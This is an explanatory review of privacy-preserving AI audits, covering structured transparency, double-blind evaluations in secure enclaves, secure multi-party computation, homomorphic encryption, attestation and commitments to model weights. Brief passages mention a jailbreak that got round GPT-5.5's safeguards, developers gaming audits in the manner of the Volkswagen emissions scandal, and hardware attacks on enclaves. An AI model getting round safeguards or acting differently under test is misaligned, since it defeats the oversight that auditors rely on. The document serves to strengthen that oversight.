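# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving oversight of AI

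## The problem and the five-part framework

Structured transparency is a framework for letting one party learn an agreed fact about information that another party keeps secret. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. People used such systems long before the term existed. A secret ballot gives the public a vote count while hiding how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog lets security staff clear a bag without looking through it. Both examples come from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which set out the framework and applied it mainly to medical research, electricity meters and credit scores. Applied to AI, the framework gives outside auditors a way to check an unpublished model while keeping their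 own test material hidden.

In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) planned to test Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wanted to test the same model on its own unpublished prompts. Google did not want to give the auditors the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and the auditors did not want to give Google their questions.

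Each side had good reasons, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) set out in *Double Blind Evals*. A question the developer has seen can end up in a later model's training data, by accident or by design, and a right answer is then poor evidence of ability. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models they tested. The developer's weights represent a huge investment and can be dangerous in the wrong hands. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside auditor has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

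Auditors usually get round this by sending their questions through the developer's API, the interface by which outside programs query the model. The questions arrive on the developer's servers in plain text, and the auditor relies on a contract or a promise not to log them. The developer may well comply, but the auditor cannot check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites the example of OpenAI's o3, which the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested on a "semi-private" set of problems while holding back the fully private set. Some test sets are also hazardous in themselves. For example, questions that test a model's skill at cyberattacks may contain material that a government would not want leaked.

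Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information the developer wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the auditor requires from the developer. A privacy problem exists when these sets overlap, so that $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty. Similarly, let $P_E$ be the information the auditor wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information the developer requires from the auditor. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also not empty, the parties have a *mutual* privacy problem. In the Gemini case, the weights fall into the first overlap and the questions fall into the second, because the developer's server must receive a prompt to answer it.

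The notation makes the possible solutions easier to see. One party can give up a secret, which shrinks $P$, or the parties can reconsider $R$ and ask whether the auditor needs the weights or only the answers they would produce. Structured transparency takes the second approach. In the Gemini evaluation, the parties sent both the weights and the questions into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area whose contents are hidden from the machine's operator, and the auditors received the results. This is a double-blind evaluation because the auditor does not see the weights and the developer does not see the test questions.

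### Four obstacles to a precise flow

An information flow is the path from inputs through a computation to the people who receive its results. Limiting a flow to what the parties agreed is hard, mostly for reasons that aren't specific to AI.

Anyone who shares information loses control of it, which is called the **copy problem**. A hospital that lends patient scans to a research group can ask the group to delete them afterwards, but it can't check that the group has done so. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from machine learning. DukeMTMC, a public dataset, was withdrawn after controversy over the use of ordinary people's faces without permission, but copies and derived datasets stayed freely available online, and academic papers using the data kept appearing. A developer that releases its model's weights loses control of them in the same way. The problem also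 grows quickly with the size of a collaboration. If *n* parties all share with one another, they have *n*(*n* − 1) sharing relationships to settle, so a pair has two and a group of ten has ninety.

The **bundling problem** is the difficulty of sharing one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence shows a doorman that its holder is old enough to enter, but it also shows a name, an address and a height. The holder could cut out the date of birth and show only that, but no doorman would accept it, because the photograph and other details make the date believable. Facts are bundled either because the format doesn't let them be shared separately or because nobody would trust them on their own. Both problems occur in AI audits. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights could measure how often the model gives dangerous advice, but could also use the weights to build a rival product. The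 developer could instead report only the score, but others would have little reason to trust it, because the developer has an interest in the result.

Information can also change before it arrives. A landlord who receives a payslip as a computer file cannot tell whether the applicant altered the figures. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the **edit problem** and gives the AI example of a customer who receives an audited model and wants to know that nobody has modified it since the audit. As Bucknall and colleagues observe, a model that does well in an audit may be less useful commercially, which gives a developer some reason to submit one version and sell another.

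People have traditionally dealt with these problems by appointing a trusted third party. Tax inspectors, for example, read a company's accounts so that the public does not have to. But the inspectors then know more about the company than almost anyone else, and someone has to make sure they do not misuse that knowledge. This need to oversee the overseers is called the **recursive oversight problem**. It would be especially severe for an institute that held the weights of every leading model in order to audit them, because one theft or corrupt employee could expose the whole industry.

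The first version of the paper, from December 2020, named only three problems: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. Bluemke and colleagues added the edit problem in March 2023, citing a forthcoming revision. That revision, *Structured transparency* (Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues, March 2024), keeps all four but treats the copy problem as central and the other three as amplifying it. It also renames recursive oversight "recursive enforcement", a phrase the 2020 text sometimes used for the same problem.

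Adding the edit problem matters more than the new name. In 2020 the need for verification appeared mostly as a cause of bundling, because people reveal extra details so that others will believe the one that counts. Listing the edit problem separately treats tampering as its own problem, which a suspicious auditor is likely to raise first. The ranking also matters in practice, because Trask and his co-authors hold that nobody can solve the copy problem, while the other three often have solutions. People lose control of information once someone else has it, so the best the parties can do is reduce how much needs to be copied.

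### The five components

The framework divides the task into five parts, illustrated with a letter sent by post. The letter is the data, and carrying it from one place to another is the computation.

*Input privacy* means that those who carry out a computation do not learn its inputs. The envelope provides it, because the postal service can move the letter without reading it. The formal definition in the 2020 paper is stricter. Several parties supply inputs to one or more computing parties, which cannot learn the inputs, the intermediate values or the outputs, except for any output meant for them.

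*Output privacy* means that those who receive a result cannot infer further facts about the inputs from it. In the letter example, the writer provides it by leaving out whatever the reader should not learn.

Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse because both protect the person who supplied the data. Input privacy protects that person from whoever processes the data, and output privacy protects them from whoever reads the answer. Suppose two colleagues use a perfectly secret calculator that reveals only their average salary, which is 45,000. The colleague who earns 40,000 can work out that the other earns 50,000, so output privacy failed completely even though input privacy held. A census office can have the opposite problem. Its clerks read every form, so there is no input privacy, but the published totals may be too coarse to reveal anything about a particular household.

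*Input verification* provides assurance that an input came from the stated source and is the one agreed on. In the letter, the signature does this. Digital methods can be more selective than a signature on paper, confirming a single attribute of an input, such as its source or the period it dates from.

*Output verification* is assurance that the agreed computation was carried out correctly on the agreed inputs. In the letter analogy, this is the wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. The analogy is weak here because a letter undergoes almost no computation, and Trask and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that without computation the difference between input and output verification can disappear. Bookkeeping shows the difference better. Output verification would detect that an accountant had added up a shop's genuine receipts wrongly, while input verification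 would detect forged receipts even if the sum was correct.

In an AI audit, input verification would show which version of a model the auditor tested, and output verification would show that the developer ran the auditor's test code unaltered. The distinction depends on how one describes the information flow. The weights are an input when a test program loads them along with a set of questions. But when a customer sends a question to a deployed model, the model is the computation, so Bluemke and colleagues treat proof that the answer came from the audited model as output verification.

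*Flow governance* is control over who can approve, change or stop an information flow. It is in place when every party with a legitimate say over how the information is used is guaranteed that the flow will keep to that use. The paper's examples are a safe with a combination lock that only the recipient can open and a deposit box that needs several keys. The deposit box fits an audit better, since neither the developer nor the auditor should be able to rewrite the test alone.

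The components are separate, in the sense that a test can have four of them and still fail for want of the fifth:

| Missing component | What could go wrong in a test of a hidden model on hidden questions |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The operator of the machine copies the weights or reads the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody sees the weights, but the results are so detailed that their reader can infer facts about the model |
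| Input verification | The developer loads a more cautious model than the one it sells |
| Output verification | The right model meets the right questions, and the operator reports an invented score |
| Flow governance | One party changes the code after the other has approved it |

Not every information flow needs all five parts of the framework. In the smart-meter example from the 2020 paper, an electricity company wants statistics about consumption, and customers don't want it to infer when they are at home. Nobody gains by falsifying the readings, so the authors judge that the two kinds of privacy and flow governance are enough. An audit of a commercial model also needs verification, because the developer wants a good score and the auditor wants to be believed. Each also holds something that the other could exploit, so both need privacy. These needs conflict because the traditional way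 to verify something is to look at it.

### Messages, services and aggregation

How hard this is depends on what the information flow has to do. Trask and colleagues describe three broad kinds of flow, from easiest to hardest.

A *messaging flow* moves information from one party to another in a form that the receiver can trust and that reveals nothing else. Envelopes and encrypted messaging do this well if the sender can separate the relevant fact from the irrelevant ones.

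In a *service provider flow*, an outside party computes something and returns the result to the owner of the data. Doctors and film-recommendation services work this way, and nearly all existing providers have to see the data to do their job. Hall and colleagues built a small experimental flow in which one party held images of handwritten digits and another held the model that classified them. The owner of the images received the prediction without handing the images over.

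Their experiment also shows why the definition of output privacy has to cover every input, including the model. The owner of the images was the one reading the results, so the results posed no danger to the images. But with enough predictions, the owner might have worked out what data the model had learned from. Output verification was weak because the user had to rely on an authority that vouched for the model's owner, and Hall and colleagues admit that this "isn't fine-grained trust".

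An *aggregation flow* has all the difficulties of a service provider flow and one more, because the party that collects the information wants to learn something from it. It may be looking for a broad trend, such as average computer use, or a rare case, such as one fraudulent account. A double-blind evaluation fits best in this category, since the auditor contributes questions, the developer contributes a model, and the auditor wants to learn a fact about the model that the developer might prefer to be otherwise. Before modern cryptographic and hardware tools, flows like this needed a third party who saw everything, which recreated the recursive oversight problem.

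### Origins, and the question of ends

The name came from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, whom the authors thank in the 2020 paper and who later co-authored the revision. The underlying idea of privacy comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her theory, *contextual integrity*, people mostly care about whether information flows appropriately for its setting. Earlier theorists had defined privacy as control over information about oneself, or as limits on other people's access to it. Patients expect a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but would be appalled to find that their employer had the same diagnosis. Schools, hospitals and political life each have their own norms about such flows, and these norms protect people from harm and keep power in balance.

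Under this theory, a new technology may break one of these norms if the change serves the purposes and values of the setting. Hall and colleagues describe structured transparency as an extension of Nissenbaum's theory, which supplies the actors, their roles and the norms. The five components add technical properties that an information flow can have or lack.

Contextual integrity is partly a theory of which flows are right, whereas Trask and colleagues limit themselves to how to enforce a flow whose requirements somebody has already settled, because communities with different values will disagree about what an ideal flow looks like. The designers of an election, for example, first decide that the public should know the totals and nobody should know who voted for whom. The secret ballot is then a technical means of enforcing that decision. Likewise, a developer and an auditor could strictly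 enforce an agreement that only a pass or a fail leaves the enclave, but this would not settle whether the public deserved to know more. Trask and colleagues themselves ask for whom a given flow is ideal.

The framework moved quickly into AI governance. Hall and colleagues published their software in April 2021 through OpenMined, a nonprofit that several of the framework's authors belonged to. In March 2023 Bluemke and colleagues applied the framework to a series of AI uses. Outside researchers could examine a frontier model, and customers could check that a deployed model was the audited one. A developer could monitor the quality of a therapy app, for example, without reading the conversations. Groups that had pooled data or money to build a model could govern it jointly, and regulators could let several bodies run their own tests on the same system. These uses need much of the same software,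 so Bluemke and colleagues urged people to agree on open protocols early, before auditing firms built incompatible products.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2024 with *Security without Dystopia*, which approaches it from the perspective of state security. His building blocks are simpler than the cryptography: a limit on the number of queries, time windows after which records close, filters on which questions an investigator can ask, and permissions that several people must unlock together. Banks and statistics offices already use much of this. He argues that people should treat such controls as parts to combine, rather than assume they must choose between being watched and being unsafe.

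### Structured access

Structured access is a different idea from structured transparency, despite the similar name. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of handing the systems out. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while still allowing safe uses. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

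Structured access concerns what users can do with a model, while structured transparency concerns what people can learn and how they can use it, whether the secret is a model, a set of patient records or a list of test questions. The two overlap in practice. An API is the standard form of structured access, and Bluemke and colleagues count it as a partial answer to the copy and bundling problems because it lets a researcher study a model's behaviour without holding the weights and lets the developer cut off access if something goes wrong.

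An API, however, protects only the developer. AVERI could have tested Gemini through one, but every AILuminate question it sent would have reached Google's servers in plain text. To hide the questions as well, the parties needed to run a computation whose inputs neither could read in full.

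## Input privacy: running tests on hidden models and data

In the Gemini evaluation, Google hid its weights and the auditors hid their questions, but both sides of an audit usually have more than that to protect. Bucknall and colleagues write that a developer may also want to hide a model's architecture, its training data and how its safeguards work. A rival who copies a better architecture (the number, size and type of a model's layers) can reach the same performance with less computing power. Training data is expensive to collect and may include personal information that the company cannot lawfully share, and keeping it secret can also shield the company from copyright claims. People could use details of the safeguards to get round them.

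An auditor has reason to hide its test questions, methods and scoring from the developer. If a developer knows that the auditor will count only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, it can make the filter block nearly everything. The questions also reveal what the auditor suspects. A developer that sees many prompts about one poison knows what to fix before the next audit and what it can leave alone.

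Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and the emission controls worked properly only during the test. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

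One argument for letting the developer watch an audit is that it could help the auditors. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give auditors more information about the model. Auditors may then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues consider independence worth the wasted time. They also find that most proposals for private audits protect only the developer, and that several assume the developer can read the whole test.

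Three technologies can protect both sides at once, or come close to it: secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves.

### Splitting secrets into shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A common building block is *additive secret sharing*, in which the owner of a number splits it into random pieces that add up to the original.

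Suppose three AI laboratories had 12, 5 and 9 safety incidents last year. They want to know the total, but none wants to tell the others its own count. They agree to work modulo 100, which means they keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 138 becomes 38.

Laboratory A picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 88 and 83. It then works out the third number that brings the sum to 12, which is 41, because 41 + 88 + 83 = 212. It keeps 41, sends 88 to B and sends 83 to C. The other two laboratories do the same with their own counts:

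| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 41 | 88 | 83 | 12 |
| B's count | 67 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| C's count | 30 | 46 | 33 | 9 |
| Column total | 38 | 54 | 34 | 26 |

Each laboratory adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the total. The three announced numbers add up to 126, which is 26 modulo 100, and 26 is the correct number of incidents. B has seen only one piece of A's count, the number 88. A could have split any count into 88 and two other pieces, and every count is equally consistent with 88, so B learns nothing about A's count from that piece. The method works as long as the true total is below 100. Real systems use a far larger modulus.

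Addition is cheap because each party works on its own pieces and sends only one number at the end. Multiplying a secret by a number that everyone knows is just as easy. Multiplying two secrets is harder. If two parties hold $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = y_1 + y_2$, the product is

$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2.$$

The first party can compute $x_1y_1$ and the second can compute $x_2y_2$. But each middle term combines a piece from one party with a piece from the other, and if either party sent its pieces over, the other could reconstruct the secrets.

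A standard solution is to prepare some random numbers in advance. The parties obtain shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$, which neither of them knows, and of their product $c = ab$. Cryptographers call this set a Beaver triple. The parties then reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$ to each other. These differences look random, because $a$ and $b$ are random, and they are enough to finish the job:

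$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

Both parties now know $d$ and $e$, so each can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. For example, if they are multiplying 6 by 7 with $a = 13$ and $b = 21$, then $c$ is 273, or 73 modulo 100, $d$ is 93 and $e$ is 86. The four terms are 73, 53, 18 and 98, which add up to 242, or 42 modulo 100. The parties have to exchange messages in the middle of the calculation, and they have to discard the triple afterwards, because reusing it would leak information.

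A language model mostly multiplies its weights with the text it is processing, and a double-blind audit keeps both secret. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), who reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, explain that parties can handle a whole matrix multiplication in one round of messages. The steps between multiplications take more communication. For example, softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, needs exponentials and division, which the parties must build out of many smaller exchanges. A model has dozens of layers with such steps and repeats them all for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. In one three-party system that Das and colleagues reviewed, a model with 7 billion parameters took 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic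 per token.

### Computing on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets one party do all the computing on data it cannot read. In a toy example, an auditor wants a developer to double the number 7 without seeing it. She adds a secret 50 and sends 57. The developer doubles it and returns 114. The auditor subtracts 100, because her 50 was doubled too, and gets 14. Real schemes hide the number much better and can also multiply two hidden numbers together.

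Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, built such a system for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The user's computer turns the prompt into lists of numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server with keys that allow calculation but not decryption. The server runs the model with unencrypted weights, but the prompt and everything computed from it stay encrypted. The server returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt, though some designs split the decryption key among several parties.

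This suits an audit quite well, with the auditor as the user and the developer as the server, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. But Fan and colleagues aim to protect only the prompt and treat the weights as public. The user runs the model's first step, looking up each token in a table of numbers that is part of the weights. A developer with a secret model would have to hand over that table or find a way to do the lookup under encryption.

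The encryption scheme supports little more than addition, multiplication and shifting numbers around, so programmers have to approximate functions such as softmax with polynomials, which makes the results inexact. Encrypted data can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a procedure called bootstrapping, which is slow and adds a small error of its own.

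Encrypted language models are getting faster. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with a Llama model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same prompt length and model size on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. It also reported cutting the running time of an existing encrypted version of BERT, a much smaller language model, from 602 seconds to 24.6 on one older GPU. However, the Llama times cover only reading the prompt, and a long answer needs further computation for every token.

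### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave receives the model and the questions in encrypted form. A program inside the enclave decrypts them and runs the test at close to normal speed, while the hardware prevents the machine's operator from seeing the data inside. The program determines what leaves the enclave.

Neither party should send anything until it knows which program is waiting inside. *Attestation* provides that knowledge: it is a statement signed by hardware saying which code is running inside an enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how an audit can use it:

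1. The parties agree on the program that will control the enclave. They compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave starts up and generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprint of the loaded program and the public key.
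4. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the hardware vendor's own key and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. If something doesn't match, they keep their secrets.
5. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them. After the test the enclave publishes the result, with a second signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions.

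The fourth step gives this approach an advantage over a promise not to log the questions, because each party can run its checks before the other has anything to misuse.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with the UK AI Safety Institute in which Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions. This protects the developer from code that would leak the model's weights, but it exposes part of the auditor's method. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor instead shows the test code to a regulator and sends it encrypted. The enclave then runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that releases only a single overall result. The developer has to trust the sandbox and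 the regulator's reading of the code.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive, mostly because their enclaves had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. They also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

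Enclaves that include GPUs have removed most of this penalty. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on H100s. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, including in a test that ran a 229-billion-parameter model across several GPUs. Calculation inside the GPU is almost as fast as without protection, and the delays come from encrypting data that travels between chips. With standard software settings the loss was 30–40%, so an auditor who turns on the protection without adjusting them may see a much larger slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they assumed the hardware was secure. But their figures are consistent with those from Chrapek's team at ETH Zurich, and a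 difference of a few percentage points would hardly change the comparison with cryptography.

### Comparing cost, leakage and trust

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the same benchmarks with and without protection. In one benchmark, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered 5,153 questions. Each question took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with MPC. The whole benchmark would take under five minutes in the enclave and more than 17 hours with MPC, which also required about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic. Rajore and colleagues call the MPC overhead "tractable", which is true for a small model and a fixed list of short questions.

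Frontier models are much larger, and auditors increasingly want to watch them carry out long tasks. Das and colleagues project the time per token from published results:

| Method (system) | 7–13 billion parameters, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two parties and a dealer of random keys (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| MPC, three parties (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
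| MPC mixed with homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Without protection, a model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. Even at 115 seconds per token, an AI agent that writes 10,000 tokens during a task would need about 13 days. This excludes preparation, which for SIGMA involves about 1.4 terabytes of random keys per query.

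The rows are only roughly comparable. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results shared the same assumptions. The last row already looks out of date. If the time that You and colleagues measured grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 14 minutes for a 128-token prompt. That is much faster than four hours but still far too slow for most audits.

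All three methods leave something visible. The parties need to know the model's architecture to run MPC, so MPC doesn't protect that item on the developer's list. The security proof in *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer two-server system, explicitly allows the model's shape to leak. Fan and colleagues likewise treat the architecture, prompt length and running time as public. An enclave can hide the architecture from the auditor, although Bucknall and colleagues point out that an early trial revealed it anyway. Length and timing can reveal something about a test even when its content is secret, since a multiple-choice quiz looks different from a long conversation. The auditor can pad every question to the same length, but this adds computation.

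The systems also differ in whom the parties must trust. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. This assumption may not hold for a developer whose product is being judged. Protocols that withstand cheating are considerably less efficient. Some of the faster systems also rely on an extra party that must not collude with the others. Homomorphic encryption protects the auditor's questions without an extra party, but the auditor cannot tell from the encryption alone whether the server ran the right calculation.

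Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the hardware vendor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system whose designers trusted Nvidia, AMD and their firmware. In the demonstration, they also had to trust Microsoft's cloud, which ran closed-source code. Enclaves are also vulnerable to people with physical access. SecurityWeek reported on *TEE.fail*, an attack in which researchers put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that make attestation believable. This complicates audits because the developer may own the building that houses the hardware. The Gemini evaluation, for example, took place on Google's own cloud.

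Schnabl and colleagues note that running the test on several vendors' hardware would let people choose which vendor's attestation to believe, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because a single broken enclave would be enough to expose the model and the questions.

Of the three methods, only enclaves are fast enough today for a frontier model, and anyone who uses them has to rely on a small number of chip makers and a well-guarded machine room. MPC makes more sense when the calculation is simple and the parties have no hardware vendor they all trust, as with the three laboratories and their incident counts.

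Keeping inputs private does not make the answer true or safe to publish. Suppose laboratories A, B and C use a protocol to add up their incident counts without revealing them to each other. A could enter 2 incidents instead of 12, and the protocol would return 16 instead of 26. If A is honest, B and C can still subtract their own counts of 5 and 9 from the total and learn that A had 12. Auditing a model inside an enclave has the same two problems.

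## Input verification: showing which model and data were tested

The methods described so far do not show that the number laboratory A enters matches its records, or that the model a developer loads into an enclave is the one it sells. The main tool for making these links is the *commitment*, a short published value that fixes hidden data so that the owner cannot later swap it unnoticed.

### Commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

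Most commitments to files start with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a program during attestation. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line prompt or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A plain hash does not hide a small secret. If laboratory A publishes the hash of its incident count, a rival can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. So A picks a long random number $\rho$ and hashes it together with the count $m$:

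$$\mathsf{com} = H(m, \rho).$$

To open the commitment later, A reveals both numbers and anyone can redo the calculation. According to Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, such a scheme must be *hiding*, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the message, and *binding*, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. The random number matters for models too, because a rival who suspected that a company's secret model was really a free public one could confirm it from a plain hash.

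Another drawback of a single hash is that checking it requires the whole file. A *Merkle tree* lets the owner reveal one piece at a time for checking. Suppose a developer splits its weights into eight blocks. It hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, called the root. To show that block 3 belongs to the published root, the developer reveals that block and three hashes: those for block 4, blocks 1–2 and blocks 5–8. The checker can rebuild the root from these. With a million blocks, 20 hashes are enough.

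Opening pieces separately helps tie a particular calculation to a particular model. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that scores answers with a private model and proves each score correct. Every weight that enters a proof carries an identifier, which the verifier checks against a registered commitment. This prevents the provider from computing a score with one model and attaching the proof to another.

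A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a file. The signer keeps a private key that produces signatures and publishes a second key that others use to check them. A developer can sign the commitment to its weights, and an auditor can sign a statement that links that commitment to a test result. The signers cannot easily deny having signed, but a signature does not prove that the signed statement is true.

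### From the audit to the customer

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer wants to keep the model secret, and its customers want the model that passed the audit to decide their claims. The process has four steps:

1. The insurer finishes training and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor tests the model. If the test takes place in an enclave, the program inside recomputes the commitment from the weights it has loaded and stops if the two differ.
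3. The auditor signs a statement containing the commitment, a fingerprint of the test and the result.
4. A customer submits a claim and receives a decision, with evidence that the committed model produced it.

The fourth step is the hardest because the customer does not have the weights and so cannot hash them. The insurer could supply a zero-knowledge proof with each decision, or run the model in an enclave that attests to the weights and software inside.

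The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a draft specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, that relies on enclaves. The manifest pairs a model's identity with fingerprints of the approved serving software, and a key service unlocks the weights only for a machine that attests to one of those fingerprints. In a small demonstration, the service released the key to the approved software and refused it when one fingerprint changed. The demonstration used made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the release rule but not the hardware. The design protects model owners whose customers run the model on their own machines, but customers could also use the same pairing to check which software is producing the answers they receive.

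Checking a random sample of answers afterwards takes less computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model when it starts the service. For each answer, the server records the model's raw scores at every decision point and sends the customer a commitment to that record, so the provider cannot change the record if an auditor later picks that answer. The log takes about one kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete it after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

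### What to commit besides the weights

Much of the behaviour that customers see depends on things outside a model's weights. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which would have altered a hash of the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) had limited the length of answers. That line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for two models.

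Settings can also change how dangerous a model is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more parallel computation. OpenAI generally treated results for one as applying to the other, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risks.

Filters need their own commitment because developers often revise them after a test. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed the fix, but Transformer's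 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word for this. A commitment to the filters would have shown that the institute had tested a different version from the one on sale, though not whether the new version was better.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what a checker needs to know about the model's calculation: its architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings that control how it chooses among likely words, and the random seed. An audit of a complete product would also need to cover the system prompt, the filters, the default amount of reasoning and the tools. Tools are difficult to verify because a developer can commit to the code of a web search tool but not to the future contents of the web.

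The developer could make each of these items a leaf of one Merkle tree and publish the root. If the developer later rewrote the system prompt, it could show that the other leaves were unchanged to the auditor, who could then decide which tests to repeat.

### When an honest copy fails the match

A hash shows only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ. It changes whether a developer retrains a model slightly to fix one fault or replaces the model altogether. Providers also *quantise* models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, so nearly every weight changes slightly and the hash changes completely. The developer could register each version separately, but somebody would still have to test whether the versions behave alike.

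Comparing answers tolerates more variation than comparing files, but even an unmodified model does not always give the same answer to the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a + b) + c$ can differ slightly from $a + (b + c)$, and the order of additions depends on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

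Their own method tolerates these small differences. Serving software commonly adds random noise to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker share the seed, they add identical noise and should nearly always pick the same token. When the provider returns $t^*$ and the checker would have picked $\hat{t}$, the checker measures the gap

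$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. Rounding produces occasional small gaps, and a different model produces more and larger ones. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. A small change in temperature was harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

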